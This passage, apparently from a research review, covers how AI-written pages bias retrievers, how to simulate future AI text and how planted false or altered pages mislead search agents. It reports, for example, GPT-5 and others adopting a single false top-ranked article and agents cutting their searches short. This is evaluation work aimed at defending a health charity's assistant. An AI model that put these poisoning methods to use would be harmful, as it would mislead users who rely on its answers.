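| Human text from the same test set's source | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| AI rewrites of that text | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The same retriever can thus favour either kind of text, depending on its training. Contriever is the clearest example among the four retrievers they tested. After MS MARCO training, AI text did better in seven of eight combinations of retriever and test set, but in three of the eight its advantage had been even larger before the training. Two of the retrievers also became much worse at finding relevant passages, so their results are weak evidence about any search engine that people would use.

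A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from *Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that adds AI rewrites to human-written collections. The five retrievers trained mainly on passages marked as relevant ranked AI text above human text in all 70 pairings of retriever and dataset, though not always by a statistically significant margin. The other eight gave mixed results. When Huang and colleagues trained three of those eight on MS MARCO, all three shifted towards AI text overall.

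Their explanation starts from how this training works. Each example contains a query, a passage marked as relevant, and other passages for contrast. Under standard assumptions, the best score a retriever can learn for document d and query q is:

score(q, d) = log [ p(d | relevant to q) / p(d | contrast passage for q) ] + a constant for q

If relevant passages also tend to be more polished, polish itself will raise a passage's score. Suppose that, among passages with the same content, 60% of the relevant ones and 40% of the contrast ones are polished. A polished passage then gains log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, and an unpolished one loses the same amount, though neither answers the query better. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant had lower perplexity than the rest and used slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human passages in the same two ways.

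Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing the contrast passages from text that people had marked as relevant to other queries, so that the relevant and contrast passages were similarly polished. The average bias towards AI text was about three-quarters lower than with the usual method, and retrieval quality was slightly lower. Changing the contrast passages also changes how hard the training task is, so Huang and colleagues treat relevance training as one plausible cause among others.

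Perplexity alone explains little of how retrievers score passages. Xion and Nejdl checked whether the passage a retriever scored higher also had lower perplexity under the retriever's own encoder, and this held about as often as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues found a correlation between perplexity and retrieval scores, but it was −0.033 or weaker, which accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation. Matching the perplexity of future AI text would therefore not be enough to reproduce how a retriever will score it.

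The practical effect is clearest in the two medical collections. Every human passage in them has an AI rewrite, so half the corpus is AI-written. The table converts Huang and colleagues' findings into the AI share of the top five results, weighted toward higher ranks.

| Retriever | Main training | TREC-COVID (Covid research) | NFCorpus (nutrition and medicine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| coCondenser | Passages marked as relevant | 67% | 53% |
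| DRAGON | Passages marked as relevant | 57% | 54% |
| GTE | General-purpose mixture | 62% | 57% |
| BGE | General-purpose mixture | 49% | 49% |
| SimCSE | Unlabelled text | 42% | 44% |
| SimCSE after MS MARCO | Passages marked as relevant | 60% | 53% |

With the same documents, the AI share of exposure on Covid questions ranges from 42% to 67% depending on the retriever, so a projection that specifies the index must also specify the retriever. In the notation S(M, E), a web search engine's retriever belongs to E, because the search company can replace it without telling the charity. The retriever in use in 2028 may also have been trained on AI text, which usually biased retrievers towards AI text in Xion and Nejdl's experiments.

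Older keyword retrievers rank documents by how closely their words match the query's, instead of comparing embeddings. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested four of them in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* and found that they tended to rank human documents higher for queries written by people, and AI documents higher for the same queries reworded by GPT-4. A search agent writes its own queries, so an evaluator who tests retrieval with human queries may underestimate how much AI text the agent will read.

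### How to control simulated documents

The simplest way for an evaluator to produce the text is to ask a model for web pages, but this method has a known weakness. To train models to use search without paying for a real search engine, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) had a second model invent the search results in *ZEROSEARCH*. Their prompt tells the second model to act as Google, gives it the user's question and the correct answer, and requests five documents of about 30 words that are either "useful" or "noisy". Changing that word largely determines whether the documents contain the answer.

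Prompting alone left what they call a "noticeable style gap" between simulated and real search results. To narrow it, they collected real results, had a language model judge whether each one contained enough information to answer the query, and fine-tuned the simulator on the labelled examples. They then used different simulators to train a small model to search, and tested it with Google. It answered 31.5% of questions correctly after training with the best prompted simulator, 34.5% with the best fine-tuned one, and 32.8% with Google itself.

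The 34.5% came from training in which Sun and colleagues made the simulated results gradually noisier, which helped the model learn. With the noise held constant, the score was 32.6%, about the same as with Google, so the higher score does not show that the simulated results were more realistic than Google's. For a projection, realism matters more than usefulness for training, and this experiment measured realism only indirectly.

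A "useful" document can also contain errors. One of their useful documents correctly places Tom Dumoulin second in the 2018 Tour de France, but lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. Most of the noisy documents don't mention the answer, whereas a misleading page would give a wrong one. An evaluator therefore needs separate controls for whether a page contains the answer, whether its other facts are correct, and whether it argues for something false. The prompt for ordinary pages should also omit the answer, because real publishers have no answer key and their AI pages will contain mistakes that supplying the answer would prevent.

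### Writing by models that do not exist yet

Fine-tuning closes a style gap only when the evaluator has real examples to imitate. The hardest problem in building a projected environment is that no examples exist of what AI models will publish in 2028.

The problem affects only part of the index. In the central case of the turnover model, AI pages make up 34% of the stock in August 2028. If AI pages disappear at the same rate as other pages, those that account for about 14 of the 34 percentage points are already online, and the evaluator can sample them directly. The pages that make up the other 20 points will be new, and models not yet released will write much of their text.

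Using several current generators is the simplest partial remedy. It shows which results depend on one model's habits, such as GPT-4o's shorter articles. There is some evidence that source bias carries over between generations of models. Huang and colleagues replaced the Llama 2 passages in five datasets with text from Qwen3-32B, a newer model from Alibaba, and the five retrievers trained on relevance still ranked AI text higher in all 25 combinations of retriever and dataset. But the size of the bias changed considerably. For coCondenser on Covid research, the AI share of the top results fell from 67% to 57%. Current models can also share a trait that their successors lack, so a result that holds across several of them may not last.

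Another option is to measure how style has changed across generations and extend the trend. The counts of AI features allow a small test of this method on past data. At the end of 2025, an evaluator who assumed that each feature would change as much in the next half-year as in the last would have forecast 10.9 em dashes per 10,000 words, close to the actual 11.2. The forecast for AI vocabulary would have been 31.5, against an actual 26.0. Extending the trend was more accurate than assuming no change for em dashes and Oxford commas, but less accurate for the other two features, including AI vocabulary. A trend may not continue, because developers and writers have a reason to remove a habit once it becomes well known.

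Sudden changes are even harder to project. Dolezal and colleagues found that their detector recognised text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but missed text from two older OpenAI models trained only to continue a passage, not to follow instructions. A trend fitted to the older models would have predicted chatbot prose poorly.

The most dependable remedy is to vary measurable properties of the text directly instead of guessing the future style. Huang and colleagues did this with length. Because the AI rewrites in *Cocktail* are mostly shorter than the originals, Huang and colleagues had another model write versions longer than the human passages. For one retriever, TAS-B, the AI share of the top results on Covid research fell from 66% to 56%. Across the datasets, the bias towards AI text usually shrank without disappearing. Length may not explain the whole change, since a different model wrote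 the longer versions, but evaluators can use this approach to see how much a wrong guess about length would matter.

This approach is limited to the properties somebody thinks of. Perplexity explained very little, though it had seemed promising. Properties also change together. For example, prompts that made articles more distinctive in the Danish experiment also made them omit more names. An evaluator who changes one property should measure the others too.

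### An example specification for a health index

Suppose the health charity's index for August 2028, half .gov and half .com, holds 10,000 pages. At the 28% synthetic share projected earlier, 2,800 would be AI-written, compared with 1,800 today. If a quarter of the pages are replaced each year, about 1,100 of today's AI pages would remain, so the charity would need to generate about 1,700. The settings below are illustrative and follow the evidence where there is any.

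| Choice | Central version | Alternative to test |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Three current models from different developers | One model writes everything |
| Sources | Each page draws on one or two existing pages about the same topic | All AI pages on a topic paraphrase one article |
| AI's role | Mostly full drafts, some edited human pages | Mostly edited human pages |
| Purpose | Plain information on .gov, partly commercial on .com | A small set of misleading pages, as a stress test |
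| Errors | Same rate as the human pages | Twice that rate |
| Omissions | About 25% of names in the source missing | About 12%, as with the journalists |
| Length | Same as the human pages | 20% shorter |
| Retriever | The one the assistant uses today | One trained on AI-written text |
| Queries | Real users' questions | The same questions reworded by the assistant |

Testing every combination of these settings would take 512 environments. Changing one setting at a time takes ten, including the central version, but it can miss combinations that matter. For example, the same rewriting prompt had opposite effects in two news collections. The charity could add a few pairs of settings it has reason to worry about, such as a single-source topic combined with a retriever that favours AI text, which is the worst case for the herbal remedy question.

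The choice of retriever may matter as much as the AI share of the index. In the half-AI Covid collection, an AI passage was about twice as likely as a human one to appear in the top results with coCondenser, but only about 0.7 times as likely with SimCSE. If those ratios held in an index that was 28% AI-written, the AI share of the top results would be about 44% with coCondenser and 22% with SimCSE. The ratios may well differ in a real index, where AI pages are not rewrites of the human pages beside them, but the 22-point gap between retrievers is more than twice the 10-point rise in AI share that the charity set out to study.

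Before running any of this, the charity should generate a set of pages that imitate the AI pages of 2026 and compare them with real ones from the same sites. It can check their length, tone, names and numbers, and how often its retriever picks each kind for the same questions. If the generated pages differ from the real ones in these ways, a change in the assistant's score may come from the simulation rather than the projected future.

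## Seeding a search index and tracing what reaches the answer

Once the charity has generated its synthetic pages, it has to place them among real ones and check whether they reach the search results and the final answer. In an experiment published in February 2026, Yu and colleagues at the South Korean search company Naver counted the AI-written documents among the top search results and among the sources cited in answers.

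The researchers took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO and used Google to collect a starting pool of ten web pages for each. They then added one synthetic document to every pool in each of 20 rounds, bringing each pool to 30 documents. A ranker chose the ten best documents from the pool, and a model used them to write an answer with citations. Another model compared that answer with the one in MS MARCO.

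The experiment used two kinds of synthetic document, both written by GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap OpenAI model. For the commercial kind, the model was prompted to act as a specialist in search engine optimisation, which means making pages rank well in search results. It received a random selection of the question's original pages, along with distinctive keywords from them, and combined these into one article. For the adversarial kind, the model saw none of the original pages. It wrote a clickbait draft and then, in response to a second prompt, replaced facts in the draft with plausible wrong ones.

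They also compared two rankers. One was BM25, a long-established keyword retrieval formula that gives extra weight to rare words. The other was GPT-5-nano, which reordered the documents by meaning. On the originals alone, the two did about equally well, scoring 0.61 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering.

### From the pool to the citations

Yu and colleagues tracked the synthetic share of three sets of documents: the pool available for a question, the top ten that the ranker chose, and the citations in the answer. They used the share of the top ten to measure exposure. After five rounds, for example, a pool holds ten originals and five synthetic documents, so the synthetic share of the pool is 33%. If four of the top ten are synthetic, that share is 40%. If the answer cites three documents and two are synthetic, the share of citations is 67%.

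| Ranker | Share of pool | Commercial: top ten | Commercial: citations | Commercial: answer accuracy | Adversarial: top ten | Adversarial: citations | Adversarial: answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| BM25 | 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% | 14.0% | 0% | 67.9% |
| BM25 | 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% | 24.3% | 0.1% | 66.8% |
| BM25 | 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% | 19.0% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
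| GPT-5-nano | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5-nano | 33% | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% | 0.02% | 0% | 66.6% |
| GPT-5-nano | 50% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% | 0.01% | 0% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 67% | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% | 0.09% | 0% | 67.9% |

With commercial documents, the synthetic share of the top ten results reached about 80% for both rankers. The synthetic share of citations was higher still, especially with BM25. Accuracy stayed between 67.7% and 70.9%.

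The small changes in accuracy are probably noise. In the adversarial tests with GPT-5-nano as ranker, almost no synthetic documents reached the top ten, so the answering model read nearly the same ten pages each time. Its accuracy still ranged from 66.6% to 69.0%. The other changes in the table are about that size or smaller, including the fall from 68.2% to 65.6% with BM25 and adversarial documents, which Yu and colleagues take as confirmation that such documents harm the answers.

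Accuracy may also have stayed stable because the answering model had learned many of the answers in training, since MS MARCO's questions cover general topics. Yu and colleagues report no run without documents, so it is unclear how much the model's answers depended on them.

GPT-5-nano's near-perfect rejection of adversarial documents probably depended on something other than accuracy, perhaps the documents' clickbait style. The judge model rated 38% of those documents correct and 48% of the originals incorrect, so a ranker that went by accuracy could not have separated the two groups so cleanly. The result is less reassuring because a more careful forger could avoid such a cue.

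BM25 let more synthetic documents through, but their share of the top ten fell from 24% to 19% as their share of the pool rose from 50% to 67%. This is odd because, if every document kept a fixed score, adding synthetic documents could never reduce their number in the top ten. The cause may be that BM25's scores shift as the pool changes, since the weight of a word depends on how common it is in the pool.

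### Why one measurement does not give the curve

An odds ratio measures how strongly a ranker favours synthetic documents. If p is the synthetic share of the pool and e the synthetic share of the top ten, then:

odds ratio = [e / (1 − e)] / [p / (1 − p)]

A ratio of 1 means that the ranker selects synthetic documents in proportion to their number. With commercial documents and GPT-5-nano as ranker, the ratio at a pool share of 50% is (0.760 / 0.240) / 1, or about 3.2. On average, 7.6 of the ten synthetic documents and 2.4 of the ten originals reached the top ten, so a synthetic document was about 3.2 times as likely to reach it as an original.

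At pool shares of 33%, 50% and 67%, GPT-5-nano's ratio was about 1.6, 3.2 and 2.0. The 1.6 is low mainly because the pool at that point held only five synthetic documents for ten places, so the ratios don't show that the preference for synthetic text doubled and then weakened. A ranker that always chose all five would have produced a synthetic share of 50% and a ratio of 2.0, and GPT-5-nano chose 4.5 of the five on average.

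An odds ratio allows for this ceiling by comparing the odds that a synthetic document gets into the top ten with the odds that an original does. When synthetic documents made up 33% of the pool, about 4.5 of them got in and 0.5 did not, giving odds of 9.2. About 5.5 originals got in and 4.5 did not, giving odds of 1.2. The odds ratio, calculated from unrounded figures, is 7.5.

| Synthetic share of the pool | GPT-5-nano: share ratio | BM25: share ratio | GPT-5-nano: adjusted for the ceiling | BM25: adjusted for the ceiling |
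|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| 50% | 3.2 | 2.1 | 10.0 | 4.6 |
| 67% | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

After the adjustment, BM25's preference is the same at 33% and 50%, so the apparent rise in its share ratio came from the ceiling. The drop at 67% remains for both rankers. This may be because a few originals match their question so well that no number of synthetic documents can displace them, or because the later synthetic documents added little that the earlier ones lacked, but the published averages are not enough to tell which.

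An evaluator who measured only the 50% point would predict the others poorly. Applying the share ratio of 3.2 to a pool share of 33% predicts that 61% of the top ten will be synthetic, which would require six synthetic documents when the pool has only five. Applying it to a pool share of 67% predicts 86%, but the actual figure was 80%.

The charity's projected index for 2028 is 28% synthetic. Depending on which of GPT-5-nano's three ratios it used, it would expect 39%, 44% or 55% of the top ten results to be synthetic. That range may be too narrow, because an index of 10,000 pages has plenty of synthetic candidates and the ceiling would rarely apply. The charity would do better to measure exposure in its own index at four or five synthetic shares, including the ones it cares about.

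### Origin and quality

The judge model rated 66.8% of the commercial documents correct, compared with 51.7% of the originals, so a ranker might have placed the commercial documents higher even if authorship had no effect.

Correctness was probably not the synthetic documents' only advantage. At a pool share of 50%, the average pool holds about 5.2 correct originals and 6.7 correct synthetic documents, more than enough to fill all ten places. A ranker that ignored origin and always put correct documents first would give roughly 56% of those places to synthetic documents. The actual shares were 68% with BM25 and 76% with GPT-5-nano. The 56% isn't a firm limit, because correct documents may be concentrated in certain questions.

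The keywords are a likely reason BM25 favoured the synthetic documents, because BM25 matches words and Yu and colleagues chose the keywords to make the documents easy to retrieve. In tests by Huang and colleagues, keyword retrievers tended to favour human text when people had written the queries. People also wrote the MS MARCO queries used here, yet BM25 showed the opposite preference. This suggests that how Yu and colleagues built the documents mattered more than the fact that AI wrote them.

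Access to the originals probably helped too. *On the Merits of LLM-Based Corpus Enrichment* (2025) compared several ways for a model to write new documents for a search corpus. The new documents were more faithful to the relevant ones in the corpus when the model used existing documents as guidance, and generated documents could rank highly. A page that merges several good pages may simply be a better result for the searcher.

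Using one model family throughout could also have biased the results, because a model may favour text that resembles its own. GPT-5-nano wrote the documents, ranked them and answered from them, and the slightly larger GPT-5-mini was the judge. BM25 provides a partial check because it is a formula without this bias. When synthetic documents made up 50% of the pool, they still took 68% of BM25's top ten. When they made up 67%, BM25 gave them slightly more of the top ten than GPT-5-nano did. Self-preference therefore isn't needed to explain most of the exposure, but it could have affected the citations and accuracy scores, which weren't compared with any model outside the GPT-5 family.

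The pools also differed from a real index. Every synthetic document addressed the exact question, and at most 20 documents, original or synthetic, had to drop out of the top ten. If 50% of all web pages were synthetic, the share among pages relevant to one question could be far higher or lower. The originals may not all have been written by humans, because Google returned them from the live web, where some pages were probably AI-written already. The 0% starting point is therefore an unknown low share. All the commercial documents drew on those same originals and never on the system's own answers, so they did not reproduce the feedback loop that Druck and Smith simulated.

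The most useful missing comparison is a pool that grows with real pages. An evaluator could add the pages that Google ranked 11th to 30th, one per round, and count how many reach the top ten. The evaluator could also test human-written summaries of the originals with the same keywords. If those reached the top ten as often as the AI-written ones, that would suggest that the results come from summarizing and keywords, and that AI matters mainly because it makes such summaries easy to produce.

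These doubts limit how widely the exposure figures apply, but don't make them wrong. The figures describe pages written in one way, by combining other people's pages and optimising the result for search. Publishers who use AI do write pages this way, so a projected environment should include them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a perspective paper on gaps in AI safety monitoring, cites the Naver experiment and calls retrieval collapse a "less established" concern than the decline of models trained on their own output, which seems a fair description of the evidence.

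### One false article in an invented web

*Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses an environment with no real pages. GPT-5 invented four worlds, each with its own laws, companies and events, and wrote 15,476 articles about them for 77 websites, 43% of which were unreliable. Since the events never happened, a model could not have learned about them in training. As a further precaution, Shah and Ozgur put each question to GPT-5 four times without a search tool and discarded any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions.

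The tested models could search the index and open any article in full. Each search returned ten titles and snippets, and the models had up to 100 rounds of tool use. In the adversarial condition, Shah and Ozgur added one false article and forced it to the top of the first set of results. Everything else in the index stayed available.

One question asks for the maximum penalty under an invented law for deploying an unlicensed AI agent in financial markets. At least four articles give the correct figure of $2.5 million. The false article cites a made-up review, puts the figure at $8.7 million, and describes $2.5 million as a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

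| Model | Accuracy without the false article | Accuracy with it ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Each figure comes from 5,870 attempts, so sampling error is small. The results for o4-mini and o1-mini don't measure resistance to false articles, because those models could hardly do the task. GPT-5 gave 72% fewer correct answers than in the normal condition.

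The models did not search much more when sources conflicted. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls without the false article and 6.61 with it. Some runs ended after one or two calls, before the model had seen any contrary evidence. In others, GPT-5 read five or six articles, including truthful ones, and still gave the false answer. The models remained highly confident even as they became less accurate. All this happened even though the models were instructed to be sceptical and compare sources.

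To check that the questions were answerable, Shah and Ozgur gave 50 of them to people using the same search tool. The people scored 98% in the normal condition and 93% in the adversarial one. They knew the world was invented and that some articles might be false. They also appear to have answered each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered the correct answer when they saw the false article. The test is good evidence that the answers could be found, but weaker evidence of how much better people are than models at spotting a planted article.

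### Later tests with newer models

Neither experiment seems to have been repeated directly with newer models, but *DRNOISE* (2026) comes close to Shah and Ozgur's design. It adds 1,650 fictional business records, such as ledgers and supplier memos, to a fixed collection of web documents. Each of its 100 questions requires the model to combine several records, and two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The adversarial condition adds one ordinary-looking document to the index that states a wrong answer outright, without forcing its rank in the search results.

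GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% to 15.7% and Gemini 3.5 Flash from 96.3% to 26.0%. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiMo v2.5, fell from over 80% to 1%. Newer models were much better at the basic task than GPT-5 had been at Shah and Ozgur's, but one false document could still make them fail most of the time. The tasks differ too much for a more precise comparison.

Unlike GPT-5 in the invented worlds, GPT-5.4 searched less when the false document was present, averaging 4.5 searches instead of 7.1. It retrieved at least one truthful record in every run but a complete set in only 16, compared with 45 without the false document. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 all the records directly, it answered every question correctly, and adding the false document lowered its score only to 91%. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore seems to occur because the model stops searching before it has found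 all the records.

The effect also depends on whether a truthful document states the answer directly. In the original design, only the false document states an answer directly. When the researchers replaced one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer, GPT-5.4's score with the false document present rose from 12% to 63%. The 12% comes from a single run, so it differs from the 15.7% average. Health sites often state their main advice plainly, so the charity should expect a smaller effect than the headline figures suggest on questions that such pages answer. It should expect a larger effect on questions where the user's circumstances require the model to combine several pages.

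Results with real search pages vary much more between models. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted misleading pages into stored Google results for 44 questions on health, finance, law and consumer technology. They tested 13 models and counted how often each recommended the product or service that the pages promoted. The rate was 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. An evaluator who tested only one of these models could conclude that planted pages are harmless or that they are a serious problem, depending on the model.

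Accurate pages can also lead an agent to a wrong answer. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added pages that correctly answered a slightly different question from the one asked. For example, suppose presenters at a ceremony first announced the wrong Best Picture winner. An agent asked for the official winner might find an accurate page about that announcement and name the wrong film. Across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average and by 17.3 at most. In one combination it rose by 9.3 points, and in some runs the model used the added page as a clue.

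This is a realistic risk for the charity, although Zhang and colleagues designed their pages to cause trouble. Publishers can use AI to produce a page for every remedy and every drug. A user who asks about one blood-pressure drug may get an answer taken from an accurate page about another. Checking synthetic pages for errors before seeding them would not reveal this problem, because the pages are accurate.

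### Rank, share and the number of sources

The share of synthetic documents cannot alone explain why the Naver and Synthetic Web results differ. In the Naver experiment, synthetic documents made up 80% of the top ten and accuracy hardly changed. In Shah and Ozgur's adversarial condition, one article among thousands cut GPT-5's accuracy by 47 points. The obvious difference is that most of the Naver documents were correct and the planted article was false. Rank may also have contributed, but Shah and Ozgur placed the article only in first position and say they make no claim about lower ranks.

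In *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, Luo and Chen (2026) tested the effect of search rank directly. They froze real search results for 225 products, replaced the main brand on chosen pages with an invented one, and counted how often models recommended the invented brand. A single altered page in first place led the two most vulnerable models to recommend it 27% of the time, compared with 1–4% when the page was in second to tenth place. The altered page was 10% of the top ten in every case, so a measure of share would have shown no difference.

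One good reason to expect such an effect is that a model that finds a clear answer in the first page may stop there, as GPT-4o did with the question about the $2.5 million penalty. Another is that search results usually put the most relevant page first, so trusting the top result is sensible until somebody manipulates the order. If rank matters this much, a small share of synthetic pages concentrated in first place can affect answers more than a large share spread below it. The Naver measure of exposure would not capture this difference because it counts first and tenth place equally.

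However, two other studies found almost no effect of rank. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, gave one misleading document to agents that research a topic at length and write a report. Averaged over six setups, the agents adopted the document's false conclusion in 66.2% of reports when misleading material was at the front of the search results, 65.5% when spread through them and 64.5% when at the back. Chen and colleagues also found no significant effect of rank in the one model they checked, Gemini 3 Flash.

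The difference may come from how the models read. Luo and Chen gave each model a fixed set of ten pages, most of which included real brands, and asked for an immediate recommendation. The agents in the Zhu study searched repeatedly for material on particular points, so they could notice a closely matching document in any position. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by giving both kinds of system the same documents.

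For such agents, when a document appears may matter more than its place in a list. Zhu and colleagues found an adoption rate of 40.5% when the document entered before the research began and 44.2% when it entered midway. The rate rose sharply when the document entered just before the agent wrote its report. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern: 9% of answers followed the added page when it appeared early and 15% when it appeared late. With 100 questions in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance.

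The number of agreeing sources also matters, and share does not capture it. Chen and colleagues found that one misleading page succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash in 39% of cases, two apparently independent pages in 55% and three in 77%. Repeating the same source had almost no effect. Luo and Chen also found that models were fooled more often when more pages were altered. But Zhu and colleagues found that additional documents had little effect, perhaps because one was enough in many of their cases.

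This matters for the herbal remedy question, where five AI paraphrases of one mistaken article could pass for five independent sources. An index that is 28% synthetic could contain thousands of varied, harmless pages or a few dozen clusters of such paraphrases, and the clusters would be much more dangerous to the charity's users.

### Real pages or invented ones

Shah and Ozgur chose an invented web so that they would know which statements were true, know that the models had not memorised the answers, and be able to change one article while keeping everything else the same. Yu and colleagues had less control in each respect. They relied on a model to judge whether real pages were correct, could not rule out memorised answers, and used synthetic documents that differed from the originals in several ways at once.

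A drawback of an invented web is that it removes some of the protection a model has in real use. It contains no publishers that the model has learned to treat as reliable, and no familiar facts against which to check a strange claim. Luo and Chen found that this kind of knowledge matters. The invented brands succeeded least in product categories where different models, asked without search results, tended to name the same real brands (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). An invented web may therefore overstate how much a false page would affect a model's answer to a question about a well-known drug.

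The invented web may be the more realistic of the two for questions about recent events. A model that the charity approves in 2026 will have no training data on a drug that regulators approve in 2027. By 2028 users will be asking about many such drugs, and the model will depend on what it retrieves. As the model ages, its users' questions will increasingly resemble those in the invented worlds.

One model wrote all the articles in Shah and Ozgur's worlds, so their style is probably more uniform than that of real websites. The worlds also contain only text. Shah and Ozgur left out sites of middling reliability, which are common on the real web, because models in pilot runs could not distinguish them from other sites. AI wrote both the true and the false articles, so the synthetic share is always 100%, and the experiment varies only whether the false article is present.

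*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search index with a model that writes one new document to match each query from an agent. The researchers set the probability that a document will be factually correct, relevant and trustworthy in appearance, and the software draws each property at random. Setting factual accuracy to 50%, for instance, makes about half of the documents the agent reads inaccurate. When three people checked 50 of the documents, their judgements agreed with the intended label 96% of the time for trustworthy appearance and 86% for factual accuracy.

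This gives precise control over exposure, which Yu and colleagues could only measure after ranking. But because each search returns only one document, there is no ranking and the agent cannot compare results before opening one. The experiment also showed that memory can hide the effect of bad documents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, agents answered many questions correctly even when every document they received was wrong.

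| Design | Example | What the evaluator can set | What it leaves out or leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents among real pages | Yu and colleagues | Share of the pool and kind of document | Whether the model already knew the answer |
| False document among real pages | Luo and Chen | Rank and number of altered pages | Whether such a page would reach that rank |
| Invented records in a real collection | *DRNOISE* | The true answer and the one false document | Familiar facts that could expose the falsehood |
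| Invented web | Shah and Ozgur | Every fact, source and rank | Known publishers and the mix of real pages |
| One new document per search | Rousseau and colleagues | Exposure to false or irrelevant text | Ranking and choice between results |

None of the five designs shows how a live search engine would treat a new page. Zhang and colleagues note that simulated search results do not capture indexing, freshness or source reputation. Google might never index most of the pages an evaluator seeds, or might rank them on the hundredth page. Researchers do not publish false pages to find out, for ethical reasons. The charity is better placed if its assistant uses a private index, because it can copy the index and run its actual retriever on the copy.

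Agents add another stage between index and answer, because they choose which results to open. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 runs of each of two models on the same questions. The added pages appeared in the search results in every run. Tongyi Deep Research, an open model, opened at least one of them in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in two. Tongyi's accuracy fell by 17.3 points and Gemini's by 3.3. The synthetic share of the top ten results would have been a poor predictor of which model lost more accuracy.

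The charity could combine two of these designs. The first would estimate how much AI text the assistant is likely to rely on in 2028. In a copy of its real index, the charity would add ordinary AI pages to raise the synthetic share from 18% to 28% and then 40%, and record the synthetic share of the top ten results, the pages opened and the citations. It would also run the unchanged index several times to measure how much accuracy varies between runs, and add the same number of human pages to a separate copy as a control. The second design would test what happens when some of the AI text is wrong and the model has no other knowledge to fall back on. The charity would invent a few dozen drugs and remedies, write consistent pages about them, and plant one false page at different ranks and then several false pages that seem independent.

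## Simulations in which the model's answers become its later sources

In the experiments described so far, the tested model's answers did not affect the synthetic documents it read. On the web, they may do so once people publish articles based on them. A feedback simulation reproduces this in rounds. The model answers questions using the documents in an index, researchers turn some of the answers into new documents, and the model can use those documents in the next round. A document is self-authored if the model that retrieves it also wrote it.

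An evaluator who seeds an index from a fixed pool can build the environment once and test ten models in it. In a loop, the next round's environment depends on both the current environment and the model, so the evaluator has to run the whole simulation again for each model. A small habit in a model's answers, such as leaving out the last item on a list, can also grow with each round.

### When a model changes its own data

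The theory of this kind of feedback goes back to Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*. One of their examples is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the borrower a high interest rate because of it, and so makes default more likely. They write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model. The usual theory of machine learning assumes one fixed distribution. Here each model has its own, and they judge it by its performative risk:

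performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so retraining on that data would return the same model. A stable model isn't necessarily the best one, because a different model would produce different data, which might be easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + s, and heads then comes up with probability 0.7 + 0.2s. At s = 0.25, the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time, so the model is stable. At s = 0.33, it predicts 83% but heads comes up only 77% of the time. The average squared error still falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because the coin has become more predictable.

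In this theory, the same model always produces the same data, but in a feedback simulation the data keep changing while the model stays the same. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) covers that case by letting the next distribution depend on both the model and the current distribution. A fixed point is a distribution that the model leaves unchanged. Answer collapse resembles a fixed point because once all the sources repeat one answer and the model repeats it too, another round changes very little.

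Brown and colleagues prove that if differences between two environments always shrink from one round to the next, a model that stays in use will reach the same fixed point wherever it starts. Feedback simulations don't seem to meet this condition. When Druck and Smith ran one question nine times from the same starting point, different names survived each time. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review, reports that retraining can similarly settle at different stable points depending on where it starts. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a stable point can be arbitrarily worse than the best available outcome, so an answer that has stopped changing is not necessarily good.

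### *Spiral of Silence*: ten rounds of factual questions

An early feedback simulation of search comes from Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*. The title borrows a theory about people who keep quiet when their opinion seems unpopular. Chen and colleagues apply it to human-written text that retrievers stop showing. They took 200 questions from each of four sets of factual questions and used five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. The simulation has seven steps:

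1. Measure retrieval and answers using only human-written documents.
2. Add documents that the models wrote from memory.
3. Retrieve documents for each question and, in some runs, rerank them.
4. Have each model read the top five and write a 100-word document that answers the question.
5. Delete phrases that reveal an AI author, such as "As an AI language model".
6. Add the new documents to the index.
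7. Repeat steps 3 to 6.

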